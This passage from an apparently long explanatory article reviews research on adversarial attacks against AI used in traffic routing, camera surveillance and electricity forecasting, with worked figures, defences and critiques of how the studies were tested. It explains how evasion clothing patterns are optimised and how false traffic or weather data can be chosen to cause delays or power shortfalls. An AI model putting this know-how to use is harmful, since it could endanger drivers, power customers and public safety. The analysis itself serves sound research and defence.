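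The convergence proof covers the attacker's search. Let *G* be the remaining distance to the target model, measured so that the target has *G* = 0. If *G* curves upwards by at least *σ* and at most *L* in every direction, then after *k* steps

$$G_k\le\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{L}\right)^k G_0.$$

With *σ*/*L* = 0.1, for instance, no more than 12% of the original distance would remain after 20 steps.

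This guarantee holds only if some permitted change to the data would produce the target model, and the attack assumes full knowledge of the data and the model. Training must also have a single solution. Neural networks often lack one, and the team leaves them to future work. The curvature condition is demanding because it implies that only one set of data is best for the attacker. The lane-change model is a support vector machine, which ignores records far from the boundary between its two categories. Moving those records slightly would leave *G* unchanged, so the experiment does not meet the theorem's condition, and the proof does not explain why the attack succeeded there.

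### A false delay on one of two roads

Wrong forecasts cause delays when drivers act on them. Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey, warn that errors in estimated travel times could send drivers onto roads that are already congested. The cost can be worked out with a standard formula, which Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, use in their simulations:

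$$W=f\left(1+b\left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{p}\right).$$

*W* is the travel time on a road, *f* is the travel time when the road is empty, *n* is the number of cars and *c* is the road's capacity. The usual values of *b* and *p* are 0.15 and 4.

Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour can take road A or road B. Each road takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour. With the drivers split equally, both roads take 11.5 minutes. An attacker then makes a navigation app add a false 10-minute delay to road A, and half of A's drivers switch to B. Road A now takes 10.1 minutes and road B takes 17.6. The total extra travel time is

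$$500\times10.09+1{,}500\times17.59-2{,}000\times11.5\approx8{,}440\text{ minutes},$$

or about 141 hours of drivers' time for each hour of the attack.

| Share of A's drivers who switch | Time on A | Time on B | Total extra travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 min | 13.7 min | 32 hours |
| 50% | 10.1 min | 17.6 min | 141 hours |
| 75% | 10.0 min | 24.1 min | 360 hours |
| 100% | 10.0 min (empty) | 34.0 min | 750 hours |

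Doubling the share of drivers who switch, from 50% to 100%, makes the damage more than five times as large, because each additional car slows everyone already on B.

Accurate data about road B would limit the extra travel time. If the app kept B's travel time up to date, B would look as slow as A once about 608 drivers had switched, and the app would stop recommending it. Even if everybody followed the app, the total extra time would be about 219 hours instead of 750. Removing the false delay quickly would also help. If half of A's drivers switched but the operator removed the delay after 15 minutes, the extra time would fall from 141 hours to about 35, plus the time needed for the queue to clear, which the formula leaves out.

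An equal split is the best arrangement in this example, so any false report that changes it wastes time. Traffic on real networks is rarely arranged so well, because each driver picks their own quickest route. In *PRADA*, Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024) modelled an attacker who sends fake trip requests to a navigation service. For instance, a restaurant owner who wants more passing cars could request fake trips on other roads, so that the service predicts congestion there and sends real drivers past the restaurant. In some of the simulations, the attack improved traffic overall.

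A small share of fake users might be enough to slow traffic. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) cites research by Söderhäll and colleagues in which fake users made up 3% of a navigation service's users and raised average travel time by about 20%.

### False alerts sent straight to drivers

An attacker can also send drivers false messages without going through the navigation service, so no AI model has to make an error. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with more than five million trips. The attacker sent drivers false alerts to avoid ten stretches of road, chosen using only a map by repeatedly picking the stretch that lay on the largest number of shortest paths.

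The number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 when 25% of drivers complied to about 29,300, or roughly 0.6% of all trips, when 75% complied. There was no clear threshold below which the attack was harmless. At 50% compliance, 9.3% of drivers had slower trips and 7.3% had faster ones. Some trips were faster because closing a road can stop drivers from crowding onto the same shortcut, an effect known as Braess's paradox. When the attacker picked the ten stretches at random, almost equal shares of drivers had faster and slower trips.

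These percentages apply to all drivers, so they depend on both how many receive an alert and how many follow it. If the message reaches half the drivers and half of those comply, the rate is 25%. Waniek and colleagues showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident, and 89% rated their likelihood of following its advice at 6 or more out of 10. People may well overstate this in a survey, which is why the team also tested lower rates. Reaching enough drivers looks harder than persuading them, since even a 25% rate would require alerts to reach at least a quarter of a large city's drivers.

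The simulation also kept the false alerts in place for 24 hours. Drivers took the shortest permitted route and did not change it when they reached a jam, which probably exaggerates the longest delays. Waniek and colleagues suggest that navigation apps ask people near a reported accident to confirm it. That could expose a false report within minutes on a busy road, although an attacker with enough fake accounts could send false confirmations.

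### What happens when drivers lose trust

Drivers who travel the same way every day can learn that a navigation app is wrong. Ka and Ukkusuri simulated 200 days of traffic on a simplified road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 links. From day 51 to 100, the app understated travel times on routes that used any of ten important links. The simulated drivers combined the app's figures with their own experience, and their trust fell whenever the app's average error exceeded six minutes.

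| How far the app understated travel times | Extra total travel time if trust stays fixed | Extra total travel time if trust can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

Loss of trust removed about 91% of the damage from the 70% attack in Sioux Falls, and about 85% in a larger network based on Anaheim, California. It removed almost none of the damage from the 30% attack in Sioux Falls, because the errors were too small for drivers to react to. Over the 50 days, the 30% attack therefore caused about twice as much extra travel as the 70% attack. An attacker who wanted lasting delays would do better to keep the errors too small for drivers to notice.

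In the 100% attack, total travel time peaked at about 54% above normal before drivers' trust in the app collapsed, an early rise that is not visible in the averages. This attack is rather artificial, since the app would be showing travel times of zero, which a basic plausibility check would reject. When the attack ended, traffic returned to normal immediately, but trust took about 77 days to recover. During that time, a correct warning about a crash would have persuaded fewer drivers to take another route.

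Ka and Ukkusuri chose the trust settings for illustration and did not measure them in real drivers. Their treatment of connected cars is especially uncertain. With trust fixed, the damage from the 70% attack rose from 29% with no connected cars to 66.5% when all cars were connected. When trust could fall, the damage stayed between 2.5% and 5.3%. That protection depends on the cars, or their passengers, rejecting bad guidance. If cars always followed their routing service, the results would be closer to the fixed-trust case.

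### Cross-checks and the attacker's response

An operator who compares data sources can act before drivers notice anything. Zhang built a detector that checks each sensor against those upstream and downstream and looks for implausible changes over time. The forecasting model receives the detector's suspicion score as an extra input. In the freeway example, this raised the forecast to 60 mph, compared with 54 mph for the model trained only against the attack.

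The defences worked much better on the Bay Area data than on the Los Angeles data. For one model on the Bay Area data, the average error on the attacked road was 41.1 mph with no defence, 14.3 with training against the attack and 11.9 with the detector added. Without an attack, it was 1.9. On the Los Angeles data, the same defences reduced the error only from 30.5 to 29.3 and then 26.6. The detector raised no false alarms on the slowest quarter of normal readings, but Zhang acknowledges that it could mistake an unusual real event for an attack. It also relies on neighbouring sensors, which the attacker may control too. When the false data extended three steps from the target road, the Bay Area error with the detector rose to 15.3 mph. It would be harder to also falsify data from outside the sensor network, such as data from drivers' phones.

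Attackers can adapt to a detector, and Eghtesad and colleagues model this as a game between the two. They used the Sioux Falls road network and two artificial networks, with 6 and 20 junctions. The attacker sees every vehicle, can add a false delay to any road, and aims to maximize total travel time. The detector receives only current and recent reported travel times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. Its objective is to keep total travel time low, with a fixed penalty for each false alarm.

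The researchers repeatedly trained an attacker against the current detectors, then a detector against the current attackers. They were looking for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Because both sides used learned approximations, the method does not guarantee an exact equilibrium.

The resulting attack was 11% to 22% more effective than the best simpler attack, depending on the network. The detector improved on the best simpler defence by 4% in the smallest network, 34% in the 20-junction network and 14% in Sioux Falls. The wording of the main result is ambiguous, because the detector limits deviations in travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38% in the paper's results section but "to" 34% in its conclusion. Since the comparison is with normal traffic, the figures probably mean that total travel time was still 24% to 38% above normal.

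Even this depends on the generous assumption that a correct alarm stops all false data for the rest of the simulation. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a real operator could block untrusted reports and fall back on historical averages and trusted sensors. Historical averages would exclude the attacker's false delays, but also the effects of any real crash that day.

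## Physical experiments on hiding people from surveillance cameras

Researchers test patterned shirts designed to hide people by filming volunteers with real cameras, because printing, folding and filming can all distort the pattern before it reaches the model. False traffic reports can be reproduced exactly in a simulation, since they are already data when they reach a signal controller. The shirts usually target a person detector, the model that finds people in each frame of video so that other software can count them, follow them or alert a guard.

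### Designing a pattern that lowers a detector's scores

A person detector proposes many overlapping boxes in a picture and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to contain a person. It discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. Several boxes usually remain around each person, so the detector finally keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

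To hide a person from a detector, a pattern must lower the score of every box around them below the detection threshold. Suppose three boxes around a pedestrian score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.30. Lowering the first score to 0.40 doesn't hide the pedestrian, because the detector still reports the second box. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) dealt with this by minimising the highest score in the picture. Once the top box falls below the next one, the next one becomes the target. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit Thys and colleagues with the first printable patch against person detectors.

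The design work happens on a computer. Software pastes the pattern onto people in a collection of photographs, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern's colours so that the highest score falls. It repeats this many times. Each time, it simulates a different view by randomly changing the pattern's position, angle, size, brightness and contrast. If *p* is the pattern, *t* is one random set of changes and *s*ᵢ is the score of box *i*, the problem is

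$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(t(p)\big)\Big]+a\,V(p).$$

The first term is the highest score, averaged over the random changes. *V*(*p*) penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which printers and lenses tend to blur, and *a* is the weight of this penalty. Thys and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Averaging favours a pattern that works fairly well from every position over one that works very well from a single position. If pattern A gives a top score of 0.10 from the front and 0.90 from an angle, its average is 0.50. Pattern B, with scores of 0.35 and 0.40, averages 0.375. The software selects B because its average is lower, and B stays below the threshold in both views.

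The 2019 patch was a printed sheet that people held in front of their bodies. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that it hid them from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. A sheet has to face the camera, so most tests of patches have filmed people only from the front. Patterned clothing also covers the back and sides.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

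Zhang and colleagues printed a shirt and a pair of trousers and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles about 4 metres from the camera. The detector was Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that researchers still often use to test attacks. By the team's criterion, the clothes succeeded in 96.06% of frames with no defence and in at least 64.84% against each of nine defences.

A frame counted as a success if the detector reported no person box that both scored above 0.5 and matched the wearer's position. The researchers drew a box around the wearer by hand and counted a detected box as a match if the two had an *intersection over union* above 0.5. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

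This criterion can overstate how well the clothes hide the wearer. If the detector put a high-scoring box around the wearer's head and chest that covered 45% of the hand-drawn box, the intersection over union would be 0.45. The frame would count as a success, even though a guard watching the screen would still see a box on the wearer.

Some of the nine defences search the picture for suspicious areas and blur or erase them, while others limit unusually strong signals inside the model. The team tested the defences against clothes designed using the undefended detector, and then against clothes designed using three models at once: the undefended detector, an adversarially trained version and a version that caps strong internal signals.

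| Defence | Success of clothes designed with the undefended detector | Success of clothes designed with three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Erasing areas with busy texture and sharp edges (IDBD) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing sharp edges (LGS) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Adding a trained border to the picture (UDF) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Painting over areas with busy texture (Jedi) | 78.9% | 87.5% |
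| Finding areas with unusual signals and limiting those signals (APE) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Capping strong internal signals everywhere (FNC) | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Outlining and removing patches (SAC) | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Locating patches with a trained model (NAPGuard) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the attack when the clothes' designers had not prepared for that defence. The attacker's knowledge therefore matters far more here than it did with false traffic queues. However, the designers optimised the clothes against only two of the nine defences, and the clothes also evaded the other seven in most frames. All nine defences protected the same type of detector, so the experiment does not show that the clothes would work against a different one.

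### Why defences against small patches fail on clothes

The SAC and NAPGuard defences use models trained to recognise adversarial patches. In the physical tests, adding either defence did not change the detector's results for any of the four sets of clothes the team made. The most likely explanation is that the defences never recognised the clothes as a patch, perhaps because they were trained on compact, square patches.

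Defences that recognise and erase adversarial patterns may not help much against patterned clothing. Erasing a small square from somebody's chest leaves the head, arms and legs for the detector to find, but erasing a patterned shirt and trousers removes most of the person. In a simulated test, clothes with a harmless random pattern barely affected the undefended detector, which had an average precision of 88.5%. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more people and adds fewer false boxes.) With the SAC defence, average precision on the same clothes was 48.5%, probably because SAC had erased parts of them.

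Defences that limit strong internal signals are instead vulnerable to larger patches. Zhang and colleagues tested one such defence, FNC, on square patches of increasing size in digital images. At the usual size, the detector's average precision was 37.3% without the defence and above 53% with it. The benefit disappeared when each side of the patch was 1.5 times as long and the attacker had designed the patch with the defence in place. A patch of that size has 2.25 times the area, so a weaker signal at each point can still add up to a large effect, as many tiny pixel changes do in a linear detector.

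Zhang and colleagues gave every patch 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, whatever its printed size, so the larger patches in this experiment must have worked better because they covered more of the picture. They suggest instead that a larger patch helps because it gives the attacker more to optimise.

### A missed frame is not a missed person

If the detector missed the wearer in 96.06% of frames, and each frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing them in all of 100 frames would be

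$$0.9606^{100}\approx0.018,$$

or about 1.8%. At ten frames a second, that is a ten-second walk past the camera. Because consecutive frames resemble each other, the real chance is higher, up to 96.06% if all 100 were identical. The range from 1.8% to 96% is too wide to be useful, so researchers have to measure how often a whole walk goes undetected.

The clothes' failures probably came in clusters. Zhang and colleagues found that most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, which shows the camera less of the pattern. From the front, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Somebody walking straight towards a camera might therefore stay hidden throughout, but crossing its view might give the detector many good chances in a row to spot them.

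Every success rate in the physical comparison of defences is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the team tested 128 frames, 64 for each wearer. The results list the undefended rate as 96.09%, which matches 123 misses and 5 detections, while the abstract gives 96.06%. Whatever the number of frames, any rate below 100% means that the detector found at least one of the two wearers at some point while they turned.

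Whether five detections matter depends on how the surveillance system uses them. If detections were independent between frames, a system that alerts a guard after a single detection would catch the wearer in about 98% of 100-frame walks, while one that requires three detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, would do so in about 0.6%. Clustering would raise the second figure, because a detector that finds someone side-on is likely to find them again in the next frame.

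Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed clothing to hide a person throughout a walk rather than in single frames. Averaging the detector's scores across frames can favor the wrong pattern. For example, if pattern A scores 0 and 0.70 in two frames, its average of 0.35 looks better than pattern B's 0.375, even though the detector finds the person wearing A in the second frame. Zhou and colleagues give more weight to frames with higher scores, which brings A to about 0.56 and B to about 0.38, so B correctly ranks as better.

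They report that the printed garments worked reliably in indoor and outdoor recordings. However, their "sequence-level" success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, calculated for each video and then averaged. A rate of 90% could mean that nine out of ten people stayed hidden for the whole video and the tenth was visible throughout, or that the detector found all ten people in a tenth of their frames. The team's second measure, the average score in each video's highest-scoring frames, is a better indicator of a wearer's chance of remaining undetected.

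### Distance and unfamiliar detectors

A shirt that spans 120 pixels of a picture at 4 metres spans only 24 at 20 metres. At that distance, the camera merges several printed dots into each pixel, so a fine pattern of black and white dots turns grey. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* by building patches from larger blocks of colour.

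To compare patches fairly, the team showed them on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The new patches usually lowered the detector's scores more than the 2019 design did. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance, although the results were erratic. With real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations the team tried.

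Distance makes ordinary detection harder too. The detector's scores for the cut-outs also fell with distance when they carried no patch or one with random colours. Without such a comparison, researchers could credit a pattern with hiding somebody the detector would have missed anyway. Averaged over all viewing angles, the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' clothes fell with distance against most defences, but it stayed above 20% throughout.

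*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* describes a harder test, with patches in a desert and a detector trained on images from aircraft and satellites. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found attacks much more difficult under these conditions than in earlier tests and concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated". A street camera is much closer to its subjects than a satellite, so this result applies only loosely to cities.

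Bagley and colleagues designed their patches using the parameters of an old detector, YOLOv2, but a person on the street usually doesn't know which model a city's cameras use. In digital tests, the patches worked well against some detectors they weren't designed for, but left Faster R-CNN with about 70% of its average precision. The team also physically tested the patches on other detectors, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Leaving out failures like this makes printed patches look more reliable than they are.

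Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, had much better results in digital tests. Their method lowers the detector's scores, shifts the boxes away from the person and disrupts the step that deletes duplicate boxes, because a detector might recover from an attack on only one of these stages. Across eight detectors and two image datasets, average precision fell below 45% of its normal level, whichever detector was used to design the patch and whichever was attacked.

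The physical trials were much narrower. Volunteers wore a 24-centimetre patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as a typical long range for surveillance, but a camera mounted 4 metres up is about 2.7 metres from the chest of a pedestrian standing directly below it. The trials varied distance and angle, so they also do not show whether a printed patch works on detectors it was not designed for.

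### Trackers and thermal cameras

Many surveillance systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one person's path. If a detector finds a woman at the edge of a square, misses her for two seconds and finds her again near the middle, the tracker can join the two sightings and fill in the path between them. The 2026 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* therefore recommends measuring whether a system keeps each identity attached to the right person over time.

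An attack can also cause a tracker to swap the identities of two people who pass each other, so that it assigns the first person's later movements to the second. The number of people in the square stays correct, but a bystander ends up with a false record of where they went. Other attacks create boxes where nobody is standing, which could waste guards' time or hide a real alert among false ones.

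A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so a dye pattern designed for visible light may have little effect on it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested clothing that changes the wearer's heat pattern. Eight volunteers took part, and the team analysed 6,000 frames from 100 videos filmed from 3 to 7 metres away.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
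|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random heat pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised heat pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |

Even with a random, unoptimised pattern, the detector can fail in about a quarter of frames. The optimised clothing worked less well above roughly 30°C, because the pattern stood out less from the wearer's body heat. Zhu and colleagues required a score of at least 0.7 for a detection, while Zhang and colleagues required 0.5. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because a box scoring 0.6 would count as a miss in Zhu's thermal experiment but a detection in Zhang's.

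The thermal clothing looks ordinary to people and visible-light cameras, and Zhang and colleagues' clothes should look fairly ordinary to a thermal camera. A system with both kinds of camera could report a person whenever either one detects them. If the thermal camera missed Zhang and colleagues' clothes outdoors as often as it missed ordinary clothing, and its errors were unrelated to those of the visible-light camera, both cameras would miss the wearer in about 0.96 × 0.084, or 8%, of frames. The system would also produce the false alarms of both cameras.

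RAND, an American research organisation that has examined such attacks in a military setting, likewise expects combining different kinds of sensors to reduce the risk. This would not remove it, because researchers have already built patches and clothing that target visible and thermal cameras together. Some of this clothing has a heated pattern that the wearer can switch on, so a guard who checked the system while the pattern was off would notice nothing unusual.

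### Project noRecognition

The best-known recent attempt to use these patterns in public is noRecognition, a clothing project by the security researcher Bill Swearingen. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that work against 11 vision models. He told the magazine that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me" and that he was now looking for one pattern that works on many. He presented the project at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, and a campaign to raise $5,000 brought in more than $40,000.

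The number of tests shows how widely Swearingen searched but gives almost no indication of how well the clothes work outdoors. According to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), much of the work was still in simulation in June, and Swearingen hoped to test the patterns on real cameras soon. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

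TechSpot reports that for the project's first public test, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company known for licence plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. Unlike the rigid surface of a car, a shirt folds as its wearer walks, so even a clear success with the Yaris would reveal little about whether the clothing works.

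hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio blog, gives figures for simulated clothing. A detector taken from a commercial camera's software missed the wearer in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%, and found them in the other 92. These tests used people who had not appeared in the images used for the design. Using the camera's own model also removes some of the doubt about unfamiliar detectors, though only for that camera.

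The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, since any large garment hides some of the body's shape. In the blog's example, if black clothes went undetected in 10% of tests and patterned ones in 65%, the pattern would account for 55 percentage points. The blog doesn't report how often the black garment went undetected in the 240 tests, so the pattern's own contribution to the 61.7% is unclear.

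Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, saw a shirt by another designer, Simon Weckert, demonstrated in person. A demonstration may show that a shirt can confuse a camera, but a buyer would also need to know how often it fails.

### Faces and searches of recorded video

Hiding a body and hiding a face are different tasks, although people often describe all this clothing as protection from facial recognition. A facial recognition system first finds a face, then converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored ones. If it searches the whole picture for faces, it may find someone the person detector missed. Zhang and colleagues' shirt and trousers leave the face uncovered.

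Recent evidence on faces is more limited. *The $15 T-Shirt That Fools Facial Recognition 99% of the Time* (2026), a blog post by the company CaraComp, describes research at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences in which a face printed on a T-shirt defeated one common type of detector 99% of the time. Despite the post's title, that figure is for finding faces, not matching them to names, so a system that also detected the wearer's real face could still identify them. Two of the noRecognition project's 11 targets are face-matching models, and one of the project's aims is to make them misidentify the wearer as somebody else, which could get an innocent person into trouble.

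None of these experiments tested the vision-language models that can search recorded video for a typed description, such as "man with a red backpack". A pattern that lowers a detector's box scores might have no effect on such a search if the model examines the whole frame. The clothing could make its wearer easier to find, since few people on a street wear a bright, repeating pattern and an investigator could describe it in the search.

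### The dispute over evading surveillance

Some researchers treat these patterns mainly as a danger to the public. Bagley and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may protect "the perpetrator's privacy" but warn of serious consequences for public safety. Yan and colleagues describe missed pedestrians as a threat to both traffic safety and public security. On this view, a burglar could walk past a camera meant to alert guards, and residents would lose protection they paid for.

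Supporters see the clothes as a way to resist surveillance imposed without their consent. Swearingen connects the project with privacy, consent and bias, and cites studies in which facial recognition falsely identified people with darker skin 10 to 100 times as often as people with lighter skin. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, quotes a commentator who calls the clothes "a visible sign of resistance" even if they don't work perfectly. The clothes can serve that purpose regardless of their attack success rate, and conspicuous ones may serve it better.

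The clothes do not stop a camera from recording, so a police officer investigating a burglary, or an intruder who had hijacked the camera, could still see the wearer in the video. Automated analysis matters more for the thousands of passers-by whose footage nobody would otherwise watch, because it can turn that footage into searchable records of where they go. In principle, the clothes therefore protect better against routine mass tracking than against a determined investigation. But one detection may be enough to create a record, and someone who wore the same distinctive shirt every day would make their own routine easier to reconstruct.

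Schneier, a security expert, worries that the clothing is "mostly security theater". He argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern could stop working after a software update. The wearer would get no warning. A shirt that seems to offer protection could leave a protester who fears arrest worse off if they rely on it and go somewhere they would otherwise have avoided.

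The choice of test subjects adds to this problem. Zhang and colleagues' two wearers were aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 centimetres tall. Their design method allows some variation in body shape, but they did not test it on a shorter person or a wheelchair user. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) argues that inadequate physical tests can contribute to discrimination and prosecution, particularly for vulnerable minorities. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the paper also recommends that tests cover different heights, weights, body shapes and mobility aids.

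A pattern that works could endanger the wearer, because driverless cars and some pedestrian crossings also use cameras to detect people. The wearer can't choose to hide from a police camera but stay visible to a car. A car that also has radar or laser sensors would depend less on its cameras, but a pedestrian can't tell how much its software relies on each sensor.

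## Experiments on AI in utilities and public services

Fooling one model does not always change what the larger system does. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), a work in progress from November, gives the example of an attacker who wants to stop a self-driving car. A fake obstacle may fool the car's vision model, but a car programmed to overtake obstacles will change lanes and keep driving.

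They treat the system as a series of states and calculate the best attack for each one. Suppose the attacker can force the next step with probability *α*, and the system would have taken that step anyway with probability *q*. The chance of reaching the next state is then

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)q.$$

If *α* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, an attacker's chance of succeeding at one step is 0.55. An attacker who needs three such steps in a row succeeds about 17% of the time. Utilities have many such steps, because a model's output usually passes through other software, staff and safety equipment before it affects a resident. Most experiments on utilities measure only one or two of these steps.

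### Altered weather in electricity forecasts

A grid operator forecasts the next day's electricity demand, or load, to decide which power stations to run. Large stations can take hours to start, so a low forecast can leave the operator short of power, while a high one means paying for generators it doesn't need. The operator keeps the forecasting model on its own computers but often gets temperature forecasts from an outside weather service. An attacker who alters those temperatures can change the load forecast without tampering with the model.

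In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked three neural networks trained to forecast electricity demand from Swiss demand and weather data. Altering the temperature data by up to 4°F (2.2°C) raised the average forecast error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. They used two black-box attacks, one using a substitute model and the other querying the real one.

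In a simulated grid with seven generators, the falsely low forecasts forced the operator to cut off some customers on 19 of 70 days with the substitute-model attack and on 22 with the query attack. The forecast errors were much larger than the operator's reserve, which was 3% of forecast demand. For example, if real demand is 9,000 MW and the forecast is 10% too low, the operator plans for 8,100 MW plus a reserve of 243 MW, which leaves 657 MW uncovered unless the running generators have spare capacity. Falsely high forecasts only raised costs, adding roughly $290,000 to $360,000 on the worst days to a normal daily cost of about $1.7 million.

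Power cuts would probably be less frequent in reality, because the simulated operator could not import electricity, start another generator during the day or correct the forecast as real demand came in. The substitute model also used the same training data as the operator's model, and Chen and colleagues say that using different data could weaken the attack. An attacker would still have to break into the weather service or intercept its data. Attackers could also target forecasting companies. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major American one.

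Smaller errors in demand forecasts may matter after a blackout, when the operator reconnects customers in stages and has little generation running. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a standard test network divided into four microgrids, areas small enough to run on their own local generation. The attacker altered the weather data used to forecast demand at seven points on the network. In one microgrid, changing four weather values left 81% of demand without power. The shares in the other three were 22%, 1% and 0%.

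The worst-hit microgrid failed at a stage when demand was 2,844 kW and the false forecast was 2,822 kW. The gap was less than 1%, but the microgrid's balancing equipment could not raise its output fast enough to close it. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than that. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate when nobody attacks it, so their result may be evidence of the danger of restoration plans with too little margin more than of the danger of attackers. A real operator might also leave one building disconnected and try again.

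### Why a large forecast error can do little damage

Some factories save money by running when electricity is cheap, a practice called demand response. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked the price forecasts that such a factory would use, with German market data. One attack simply made the forecast as wrong as possible. The other tried to turn the day's prices upside down, using the target

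$$\hat y=\mu-3(y-\mu),$$

where *y* is the original forecast for an hour and *μ* is the day's average.

Suppose the forecast prices for three hours are 40, 60 and 80 euros. An attack that adds 100 euros to each causes a large error, but the first hour still looks cheapest, so the factory's plan stays the same. A second attack reverses the order of the prices. It aims for forecasts of 120, 60 and 0 euros, which would make the factory run in the most expensive hour. In the simulations, the first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the second but cost the factory less.

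Even the more harmful attack did limited damage when the changes were small enough to escape notice. The factory kept about 90% of its savings, so a very flexible plant that normally saves 8.3% of its electricity bill would still save about 7.5%. The attacker knew the model's parameters, and an outsider would probably do less damage. However, Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye which changes a person would notice, and they expect attacks designed around the factory's schedule to give a more rigorous test. According to the literature review in *Mind the Intention* (2026), researchers have already proposed forecast attacks that target operating costs.

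### Repairing false meter readings

The newest forecasting models learn from many kinds of time series before a utility uses them, so they need little or no local data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for these models. The defence assumes an attacker who controls some electricity meters and can query the forecaster. A detector examines each batch of readings, and a repair program smooths any rejected batch using a similar period from the same customer's history.

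On three public datasets, the best version of the detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of about 0.92 or higher. The detector built into a commercial forecasting model never scored above 0.32. Neither of the two attack methods tested was designed to evade the new detector, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

The repairs look weaker. They reduced the error in the readings by 35% to 83%, but the remaining error was above 1.5 on every dataset. Replacing every reading with the customer's true average would have given an error of 1, although an operator under attack wouldn't know that average. How much the repairs helped the forecasts depended on the forecasting model. They cut the forecast error by 39% to 89% with TimeLLM, in one case from 0.83 to 0.42, but by only 9% to 45% with TimesFM.

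Repair also worked less than half as well during rare events as in normal conditions, because the customer's history contained nothing similar. A utility may need its forecast most during such events. None of these four studies tested an attack on a forecast in actual use.

### Fake discounts that change real demand

An attacker can also manipulate electricity demand instead of the forecast. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines a fake message offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. If enough people respond by charging their electric cars at the busiest time, local power lines overload. This attack doesn't require an AI model to make an error, and neither do the false traffic alerts that some of the same researchers later simulated in Chicago.

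The team asked 5,124 people how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to use the discount and to forward the message. To allow for exaggeration, the team converted the answers into probabilities in three ways, which turned a 5 into 50%, 25% or 12.5%. They then simulated the message spreading among a million people, each of whom might forward it to up to three friends. When the attacker sent it to 30% of the population, 9.4% to 26.8% of the whole population complied.

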